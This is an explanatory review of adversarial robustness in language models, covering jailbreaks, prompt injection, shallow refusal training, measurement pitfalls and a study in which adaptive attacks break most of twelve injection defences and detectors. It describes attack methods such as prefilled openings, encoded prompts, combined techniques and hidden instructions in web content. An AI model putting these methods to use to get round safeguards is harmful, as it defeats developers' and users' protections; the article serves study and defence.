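# Adversarial robustness in language models: what training, testing and deployment each contribute

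## What adversarial robustness is and what adding it later would mean

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving as intended when someone searches for inputs that make it fail. Researchers first studied it in spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers. Since 2023 much of the work has concerned large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these assistants to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding wordings that get past the refusals. Most of this training happens after a model has learned nearly everything it knows. That timing may be why the refusals fail, and developers may have to build robustness in from the start.

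### How an assistant is made

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the stages of training in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in raw text from the internet. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text. Given the opening lines of a guide to picking locks, it will tend to write the rest.

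Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and in NIST's example it takes three steps. First, people write ideal answers to a modest number of requests, and the developer trains the base model to predict those answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers roughly as people would. Finally, the assistant produces its own answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some developers have an AI model compare the answers instead, following a written list of principles.

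Language models learn to refuse during post-training. Some of the example answers are refusals, and in the comparisons, the preferred answer to a dangerous request is one that declines. NIST adds that attackers can later target these interventions to recover the capabilities the developer wanted to curb.

To turn a finished model into a product, the company that deploys it usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation, and may run separate programs that check requests and answers. Much of the disagreement about "adding robustness later" is about whether these additions count.

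### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the attacker

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its developer meant it to refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a bookshop's assistant never to give away the ending of a detective novel. The assistant politely refuses when a customer asks for the murderer's name. But when another customer asks for a letter of apology from the murderer to the victim's family, the assistant writes one and signs it with the murderer's real name. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most of the harmful requests in a domain, though researchers set the threshold for "most" separately in each study.

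In a prompt injection, content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, contains instructions that make the model act against its user's intent. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise some reviews of umbrellas. One page contains white text on a white background that tells any AI system to recommend a particular brand. The user never sees this text, but the summary recommends that brand. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through one channel. The same flaw underlies SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

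*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack that defeats the model designer's intent and a prompt injection as one that defeats the user's. A jailbreak typically yields content dangerous to the public, while an injection can leak a user's files or send emails in that user's name. Injections matter most for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or a mailbox. Usage of the terms varies. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats jailbreaking as a possible subclass or goal of prompt injection, and reserves "indirect prompt injection" for the umbrella kind of case.

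Any claim that a model resists such attacks needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can see, and what resources they have. *SoK* (2026), a systematic study of jailbreaks, uses a fairly typical one, in which the attacker wants output that violates the safety policy, with little effort and by methods that also work on other prompts and models. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only the model's answers but can revise the prompt and try again. In the white-box setting, the attacker also has the weights and can compute how each change to the prompt affects the output. The study excludes retraining the model and prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. Developers can't prevent either with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, so a good result under this threat model would not establish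 that an open-weight model resists attack.

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define as the fraction of attacks that a judge rates successful. They treat it as an estimate of something that nobody observes directly. A threat model, in their formal version, has three parts: a criterion *s* for what counts as a harmful response, a distribution *D* of harmful requests, and conditions *C* on the attacker's resources and information. With one attempt per request, the quantity of interest is the probability that a request drawn from *D*, once the attacker has transformed it, produces a response that meets *s*. An experiment replaces *D* with a finite list of *n* requests and *s* with a judge *J*, either a person or a program, that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure:

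attack success rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *J*(response to transformed request *i*)

Readers can learn very little from an attack success rate such as "5%" without knowing the judge, the list of requests and the rules on attempts. For example, an attacker who may retry will succeed more often than one who gets a single attempt.

### The average case and the worst case

The loss ℓ(*x*) is a number that is high when a model does badly on input *x*. Ordinary machine learning aims for a low expected loss, E[ℓ(*x*)], over the kinds of inputs people normally send. Worst-case performance is measured by max ℓ(*x*), the highest loss over every input the attacker can reach. Adversarial training puts this maximum inside the training objective by training the model on attacks against its current version.

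Average loss can be close to 0 even when worst-case loss is 1. Suppose that a developer tests an assistant on 10,000 dangerous requests drawn from ordinary use, and it refuses 9,990 of them. With a loss of 1 for each request it fulfils, its average loss is 0.001 and its score is 99.9%. Suppose also that all ten requests it fulfilled were phrased as crossword clues. An attacker who notices this can rewrite the other 9,990 in the same way. The attack success rate over the whole list may then approach 100%, although the model's weights and its worst-case loss have not changed, because the attacker now chooses the wording.

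In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 hazardous prompts to eight open-weight systems, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques, and scored both sets of answers by the same standard. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap, defined as the share of safe answers to plain prompts minus the share of safe answers under attack. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three systems with 31 billion parameters or fewer, which leaves an average near zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than they gave to the plain prompts.

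These results do not establish that the larger systems are robust. Maple and colleagues offer several other explanations, including that a system may have failed to understand the rewritten prompt, or may have refused because the prompt looked like a jailbreak, whatever the request inside. A system that refuses for the second reason would also block harmless requests that look odd. Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores, because a system that does nothing is trivially safe. The figure of 18.65% is also an average over eleven known techniques, with one prompt per attempt and no chance to adjust, whereas an attacker would pick whichever technique worked best on the system at hand. Results from an earlier version of the benchmark were less favorable. MLCommons, the consortium that publishes it, reported that none of 39 models scored as well under attack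 as on the ordinary safety test.

### A property of a whole system

An engineer certifies a bridge for a stated load, range of wind speeds and maintenance schedule. The bridge's strength depends on the deck, cables and foundations together, so testing a sample of the steel could not establish it. Software security also depends on the whole system and the conditions it is meant to withstand, but those conditions include an opponent who, unlike the wind, looks for the weakest point.

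In computer security, according to Nasr and colleagues, a defence is robust if the strongest human attackers, with large computing budgets, cannot reliably get past it. Cryptographers go further and define security against every possible attacker within a stated computational limit. The convention is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence may rest on the cost of breaking it, but they would not accept one that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measures robustness by degree. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks the safeguards of four leading models by what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak each one reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This measure lets a developer improve a safeguard without claiming that it is unbreakable,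 but it does not establish how high the price should be for a given danger.

The stated conditions also include how the model is set up. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) expresses the attack success rate as a function of the model, the attack and the "operational state", which is chiefly the system prompt. Earlier studies typically kept that state at a plain default. If robustness varies with it, a bank's assistant and a school's homework helper may resist the same attack to different degrees even with identical weights, and a claim that the model is robust is incomplete unless it specifies the setup.

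### From image classifiers to chat models

The modern study of the problem dates from 2013. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could alter malicious files so that a trained detector let them through, and Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. Later work set precise limits on the attacker, which gave "the worst input an attacker can reach" an exact meaning. For example, Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, tests image classifiers against an attacker who may shift each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. Progress was poor even within such limits. Nasr and colleagues recall that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences from leading conferences, and that algorithms that needed little computation broke them far better than any human could.

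In 2023 researchers took up the same questions for chat models. Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find strings of characters that made models comply when a user appended them to a harmful request, and strings found on open-weight models also worked on closed ones. Nasr and colleagues report that the search took 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of 20 tokens. Robey's thesis describes a cheaper method, in which one language model writes and revises jailbreaks against another. It needed on average 34 seconds and about three US cents to succeed against the models of the day. Greshake and colleagues meanwhile described prompt injection through web pages and other outside content. Defense is harder for language than for images because an attacker can type anything, so no small numerical limit separates allowed changes from forbidden ones, and because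 inventive people still routinely outdo automated attacks. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed survey of the science, finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

### Two readings of "cannot be added after training"

On one reading, the claim is that changing a model's weights in a late round of fine-tuning cannot make it robust, because the round comes too late or affects too little of what the model has learned. A single model that withstood strong attackers solely because of its last round of training would refute this. Developers already try to add robustness this way, so the claim can be tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they use adversarial training on almost all of the most advanced models.

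On the other reading, the claim is much stronger: no component that a developer adds later, inside the model or outside it, can protect the whole system. An ordinary model that withstood attacks behind a good enough barrier would be enough to refute this. Possible barriers include the deployment measures NIST lists that don't change the weights, such as detectors that end harmful conversations, account monitoring, and query limits. Anthropic describes the safety classifiers it launched with its model Claude Fable 5 as AI systems that accompany the model and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. Such a classifier also needs training, but the developer can replace it without retraining the main model.

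External components have their own weaknesses. NIST warns that attackers can fool detectors too, and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. When that happens, the detector adds less protection than its separate test score suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in its second update, compares layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack can get through if the holes line up. Open-weight models may have no external safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without any, so the model's protection has to be in the weights.

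A developer could therefore be right both to distrust late fine-tuning and to add a classifier the week before release. Researchers can test the claim about weights by retraining a model and then attacking it, but to test the claim about systems they must run trials of complete products with every safeguard switched on. The two kinds of evidence do not support the same conclusion equally strongly.

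## Why safety training at the end leaves harmful behaviour reachable

### What refusal training changes

A language model writes each token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picking one. Refusal training adjusts those probabilities. If a developer trains a base model on a dangerous request followed by "I cannot help with that", each update makes "I" more likely after the request, "cannot" more likely after "I", and so on. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of whole refusals.

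Both steps change the model's most likely replies to certain questions, but neither erases dangerous knowledge from its weights. The bookshop's assistant can still name the murderer, and it needs to be able to so that it can discuss the novel with customers who have finished it. Developers also limit the change on purpose. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt point out in *Jailbroken* (2023) that InstructGPT's training objective includes a penalty for drifting from the base model's probabilities and a term for predicting ordinary text well. Without such terms the assistant could lose much of what it learned in pretraining, but including them means that safety has to compete with other goals throughout the training.

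### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two causes. One is competing objectives. A model has learned to continue text plausibly and to follow instructions as well as to refuse, and a prompt can bring these into conflict. Suppose a customer tells the bookshop's assistant to begin its reply with "Happy to help! The murderer is". Beginning cheerfully is harmless, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. After those words, ordinary text would almost never continue with a refusal, so the assistant gives a name.

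The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand kinds of request it has never learned to refuse. The request for a letter of apology from the murderer is an example if the developer trained the assistant only on direct questions about the ending.

To test the idea, Wei and colleagues ran 30 attack methods, most of them built around these causes, against GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful prompts based on the developers' own red-teaming and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. For each prompt, at least one method worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude. They also ran control versions of two attacks. On GPT-4, an instruction to open with an enthusiastic phrase worked on seven prompts, while the control, an instruction to open with "Hello!",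 worked on only two. An instruction not to use the usual words of refusal worked on eight prompts, while the control, which reversed that instruction, worked on none.

More capable models were sometimes easier to attack. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of prompts written in Base64, a standard encoding of data as plain characters. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 3%, mainly because it could not read them. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data alone would not solve the problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

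Training against known attacks helped only with those attacks. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the set, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to do so, but other methods still worked. Combining techniques was especially effective. Three techniques that worked on 0%, 16% and 38% of the 32 prompts against Claude worked on 66% when combined. That is 21 prompts, while the three could have covered at most 17 separately, so the combination worked on at least four prompts where none of the three worked alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this effect by using compound attacks to test whether safety training generalises beyond the patterns it covered.

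These success rates describe models from early 2023. The explanation has lasted longer, but the evidence for it is indirect. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the weights or training data of closed models, and an attack designed around a hypothesis can succeed for some other reason. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as "a prominent hypothesis" and the reasons for the failures as insufficiently understood.

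### Safety in the first few tokens

Even where refusal training covers a request, it may alter very little of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and chat versions of two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They took 330 harmful instructions, paired each with a harmful answer, and fed both versions the same text. At each position *k* in the answer they measured how far the two versions' predictions differed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

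*D*(*k*) = Σ *p*<sub>chat</sub>(*v*) × log [*p*<sub>chat</sub>(*v*) / *p*<sub>base</sub>(*v*)]

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and each probability is conditional on the instruction and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. The divergence is 0 when the two models' predictions are identical. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

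Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

*P*(answer | request) = *P*(first token | request) × *P*(rest | request, first token)

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability of the answer's first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring this product to 0 by setting the first probability to 0 while the second stays at 1. The model then never starts the answer itself, but always completes it if someone else supplies the first token.

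Changing only how answers open is enough to pass ordinary tests because base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. With no opening supplied, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%, and for Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Post-training then does little to change the model's behaviour beyond the opening. People who write example answers do not begin a dangerous explanation and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, it receives almost no penalty for what it would have written after a different opening.

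Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on the size of the training updates. Training on an example answer raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the opening "I" a probability of 0.02, 1 − *p* is 0.98. If it gives "request" a probability of 0.99 after "I cannot fulfil your", 1 − *p* is 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that updates at later positions become very small if the base model is nearly certain of each next token. On Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, however, the probability of the next token rose only to around 0.5. They argue that this is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do. Even so, the proof covers an idealised model at the start of its training, and real updates at later positions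 may be weaker without vanishing.

Qi and colleagues then tried to extend safety training deeper into the model's answers. They fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on 256 examples, each containing a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they gave the model the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to switch to the refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The table gives attack success rates on the 330 instructions, as judged by GPT-4.

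| Attack | Original chat model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for a string to append | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual settings for random sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The new training made the model slightly less useful, lowering its win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the largest gain in robustness came against the attack that most resembled the new training examples. Zou and colleagues' string search still worked about one time in five, even though its usual target is an affirmative opening, which the new training had made less useful to an attacker. An attacker who knew about the training could choose a different target. Further fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the model's refusals.

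### Behaviour made rare but not removed

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument. They claim that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back. Their framework scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and splits the model's distribution over text into an ill-behaved part *P*₋ and a well-behaved part *P*₊:

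*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

The weight α is the share of the ill-behaved part before anyone has typed a prompt. A prompt *s* changes the balance, because text that is more typical of one part is evidence for that part. The odds of the ill-behaved part become

[α / (1 − α)] × [*P*₋(*s*) / *P*₊(*s*)]

This is Bayes' rule. Safety training makes α small, but the attacker chooses *s* and can make the second factor large.

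Any distribution can be split in two, so the theorem needs further assumptions to have any force. The ill-behaved part must have an average score no higher than some negative number γ after every possible prompt. It must also stay distinguishable from the well-behaved part: each new sentence drawn from *P*₋ must raise the logarithm of the ratio *P*₋(*s*)/*P*₊(*s*) by more than β on average, however long the text already is. Under these assumptions there is a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, and the number of sentences it needs is

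(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

In this formula, the length of the attack prompt grows only logarithmically as the behaviour becomes rarer. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives prompts of roughly one to seven sentences, even though α is at most about one in 66 million. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer would add only 6.9/β sentences, or 1.4 at β = 5. A protective system prompt helps more, because the length of the attack grows in proportion to that of the system prompt.

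It is much less clear whether real models meet the assumptions. Nobody can extract *P*₋ and *P*₊ from a trained model, so Wolf and colleagues used Llama 2 13B chat as a stand-in for the well-behaved part and a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for the other. When they fed the chat model text from the bad copy, its predictions converged on the copy's and its answers turned bad after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicts. The behaviours they studied were agreeableness and anti-immigration views. An opinion or a personality may well be a separable part of a model that persists from sentence to sentence, but it is an open question whether expert help with a weapon is too. Training never makes a harmful sentence impossible, because language models give every token some probability above zero, but a tiny probability for one sentence does not show that the model has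 a component that would keep producing more.

The theorem also leaves out most of what limits a real attacker. It proves that a prompt exists by constructing one from samples of *P*₋, which outsiders cannot obtain. They would need a substitute such as the fine-tuned copy, and the theorem does not bound how many attempts they would need if the substitute were poor. It concerns how bad the next sentence is, not whether a long technical answer would be correct. It also assumes that the model has fixed weights and no separate filter on its inputs. Context length, however, would hardly hinder an attacker who needs seven sentences, and shorter prompts may work because the formula is an upper bound. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust rarity as a safeguard, but it does not establish that attacks must take little effort.

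Training a model to earn a higher average reward would not remove this worry, because even a near-optimal average does little for the worst case. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward a model can reach for a given divergence from its base model. Sampling *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest reward nearly achieves this maximum, but in Wolf and colleagues' framework it lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by only (log *n*)/β sentences.

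### How much harm lies behind a refusal

Most tests record a single answer to each prompt, often by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely token. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) also looked at answers the model came close to giving. At each of eight steps they followed up to two of the most likely tokens, giving at most 2⁸ = 256 short continuations per prompt. Another language model judged each continuation, and they added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. They tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with 18 known jailbreak templates, keeping the highest total that any template produced. Under greedy decoding, none of the four models answered a plain request harmfully.

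| Model | Harmful probability, plain requests | Harmful probability, worst of 18 templates |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 |

Mistral had a perfect record on plain requests despite a substantial chance of a harmful continuation. The Qwen results are more troubling because harmful continuations really were rare until the prompt changed. Wolf and colleagues' argument would predict this pattern, though the experiment does not test their assumptions. Llama-3.1-8B assigned much less probability to harmful continuations under the same templates, so the outcome also depends on how developers train a model.

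These scores partly predict real failures. For 30 of the requests, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 answers with every template and had a different model judge them. The rank correlation between the score and the share of harmful answers ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 across the four models. However, eight tokens are only a few words, and a bad opening may not lead to a harmful answer. In one experiment, an automated attack guided by the score found a working jailbreak for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model in 73.3% of runs, but the prompt with the highest score was a working jailbreak in only 31.7% of runs. The method also discards less likely branches, and its results depend on the judge.

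### Refusals that later training hides

After safety training, companies often train a chat model further to reason at length or to work in a field such as medicine, and it may then refuse fewer harmful requests. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) asked in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* whether this further training erases the model's tendency to refuse or only suppresses it.

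Li and colleagues began with two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which gave harmful answers to 33% and 45% of the requests in JailbreakBench, a standard list. Adding demonstrations of safe behaviour to the prompt cut these rates to 17% and 23% without changing the weights, but accuracy on school mathematics fell by 11 percentage points in both models. The researchers suspected that reasoning was masking refusal. To test this, they removed the parts of the network that mattered for reasoning but not on safety data. Harmful answers fell clearly, whereas removing a random 20% of the network had little effect.

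Their method, SafeReAct, trains a small set of added weights to make the full model's internal activity on harmful requests resemble the pruned model's. Across four reasoning models, the rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from 23–45% to at most 1%, while accuracy on two mathematics tests fell by no more than two points. In a medical model, the harmful rate fell from 66% to 6%, and its score on a medical exam fell from 77% to 74%.

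The recovery of refusals after such small changes is good evidence that the models retained something useful for refusing, but weaker evidence that an original safety mechanism remained intact. Li and colleagues note that the distilled R1 models did not start from safety-trained models, so their refusals may come from pretraining or from the distillation data. They also chose how much to prune based on results on JailbreakBench, one of the lists on which they report success. The tests used lists of harmful requests, with no attacker adapting to the repaired model. They do show that a late, light round of training can restore ordinary refusals. If such small changes can hide refusals and bring them back, a test before the final round of training is weak evidence of how the finished model will behave.

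### A faulty recipe or a limit of post-training

Defenders of post-training can reply that all this evidence concerns particular recipes. Qi and colleagues' deeper training supports this reply, because it removed most of the weakness to supplied openings with only 256 safety examples. Later recipes also reach further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests a staged curriculum against standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The curriculum raised the average suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a divergence from the base model that persists through the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) spreads the change over an assessment that the model writes before it decides how to reply.

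Models also seem to detect harm that they don't act on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signals of harm grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, though they appear mainly at the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. If these signals already exist, post-training may only need to connect them to refusal at every point in the answer.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) takes the opposite view and attributes weak safety at later tokens to token-by-token training itself, whichever method the developer uses. The gains from newer recipes count against the strongest version of that claim. Lyu and colleagues raise a harder objection. They inserted a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal and found that the model could continue from it, even after refusing at length. They attribute this to an underlying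 tendency to continue whatever text is there, which a longer refusal does not remove. Their remedy is still a form of post-training, in which the model learns to recover from the most damaging of several random insertions. It improved resistance to that attack and remained competitive against several others.

Divergence curves show how training changed a model's predictions on a fixed set of answers, but attackers look for text outside that set, so the curves cannot settle the dispute. A better experiment would apply several post-training recipes to the same pretrained model, give attackers the same budget against each, and let them tailor their attacks to the recipe. It would also include a comparison model of similar ability that was given safety data during pretraining. If one post-training recipe held up against unfamiliar kinds of attack as well as the comparison model did, the earlier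 failures would be due to the recipes used. If every recipe only changed which attacks succeeded, and the comparison model did better, the timing of safety training would be the likelier cause. If all the models failed, including the comparison model, the limit would not be specific to post-training.

Wolf and colleagues' formula suggests a second measurement, which is how much longer the shortest successful prompt becomes as plain requests produce fewer harmful answers. If a thousandfold reduction in those answers adds only a sentence or two to the prompt, further training of the same kind is a poor use of effort. A training recipe could avoid this problem by lowering β as well as α, which means also making harmful behaviour harder to single out with a prompt. In the one comparison that Wolf and colleagues offer, however, their estimate of β was about five times higher for the chat model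 than for the base model. They conjecture that standard safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to call up.

For now, the weakness in the first few tokens seems to result largely from how models are trained, because modest changes to the training data greatly reduce it. The evidence on other attacks is less settled. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds the results compatible with shallow safety training in selected models, but cautions that they do not show safety as a whole to be "merely an appended filter".

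## Why the method of testing decides how robust a defence looks

The disputes over post-training depend largely on attack success rates, which researchers can change a great deal without changing the model. In 2023 one team reported that its new attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 chat model, against 31% for Zou and colleagues' string search. Chouldechova and colleagues noted that the new attack could draw 392 answers per request and pick the most promising, while the string search got only one. If a request yields a harmful answer 1% of the time, 392 draws have a 98% chance of producing at least one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new treatment against three-year survival under the old one.

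Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many attempts each one got. They tested both attacks with 50 requests on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model. An attack that rewords the request succeeded on 64% of them, using five searches of up to five rounds each. An attack that wraps the request in fiction succeeded on 32%, with only one answer per request. When both were limited to five answers per request, rewording fell to 16% and fiction rose to 66%. The rewording attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not account for the whole reversal.

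Besides the number of attempts and the grader, a reader needs to know what access and computing power the attacker had, and the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the system blocks.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker uses knowledge of the particular defence to design or tune the attack. Static tests take little effort to run, and anyone can repeat them. But the list becomes outdated as new attacks appear, and a developer may have trained the defence on the same attacks or similar ones.

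Some defences for image classifiers looked robust only because of how they were tested. The usual attack on a classifier follows the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the image most increases the classifier's error. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned that some defences merely obscured the gradient. The usual attack then failed, but images that fooled the classifier still existed, and an attacker who worked around the obstruction could find them. Nasr and colleagues cite that paper for the rule that an evaluation is convincing only if it includes strong attackers who adapt to the defence. They consider the testing of language model defences worse than the testing of image defences was a decade ago, since researchers tend to reuse old jailbreak prompts or run generic attacks with little compute.

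### Twelve defences under attack

To show how much this matters, Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, attacked twelve defences in October 2025. The defences fall into four families:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, for instance by marking the trusted text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted content.
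- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that read what goes into or comes out of the model and block what they flag.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a hidden harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the instruction probably came from the content it was reading.

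Nasr and colleagues tested the defences with four kinds of attack. The first was a gradient method like the string search. The second used reinforcement learning, with a language model proposing attacks and learning from the score each one received. The third kept a pool of candidate attacks, which one language model revised and another rated, and could query the target up to 800 times in each case. In the fourth, more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the automated method they expected to work best. They gave it plenty of computing power, let the search see each detector's confidence score, and checked all the successes by hand.

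The table gives attack success rates for eleven of the defences. Most of the static figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks while some of the content it reads contains injected instructions. The AgentDojo rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The static run did not cover the three defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked on other benchmarks.

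| Defence | Family | Static test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompt | | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% |
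| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Secret | 0% | 89% |

The 2% for MetaSecAlign is its developers' figure, and Nasr and colleagues measured 5% when they repeated the static test. Data Sentinel needs a different measure because its developers tested whether an attacker could both escape detection and make the model do a different task, and they reported almost no missed attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker escaped detection in every case and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

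Static results can make a system with no defence look robust. Without added protection, GPT-5 Mini resisted all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but the search succeeded against it in 75% of cases. A developer who added a filter to GPT-5 Mini and reran the static test would see the same perfect score that the model had achieved without the filter.

The results for MELON give a rough estimate of how much secrecy helps a defence. On the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about how the defence worked, and in 95% with a full description of it. Secrecy made attacks somewhat harder, but the search still found many that happened to avoid the defence.

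Nasr and colleagues caution that their figures can't be used to compare defences, because they followed each defence's own evaluation and the benchmarks differ. They tested whether each defence could be broken but did not study how much effort that took. They say that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attackers. The detectors they tested were small classifiers of a type that dates from 2018, except for Model Armor, whose design is not public. The results therefore don't settle how well a larger classifier, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, would do. The study also left out agent designs that fix the plan before the model reads any untrusted content, because the attacks were certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

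Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences offer no improvement over an undefended model, which seems too strong. It is about right for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 test cases, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. They believe a bigger search budget would raise the success rate on GPT-5 Mini, which may well be true, but they did not test this.

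### People and automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared the contest with the automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 20 of them, or 69%. These results don't prove that people are much better attackers than programs, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and one success among them was enough, whereas the search ran only once per scenario. As Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, this is the same flaw as in comparing 392 answers with a single answer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

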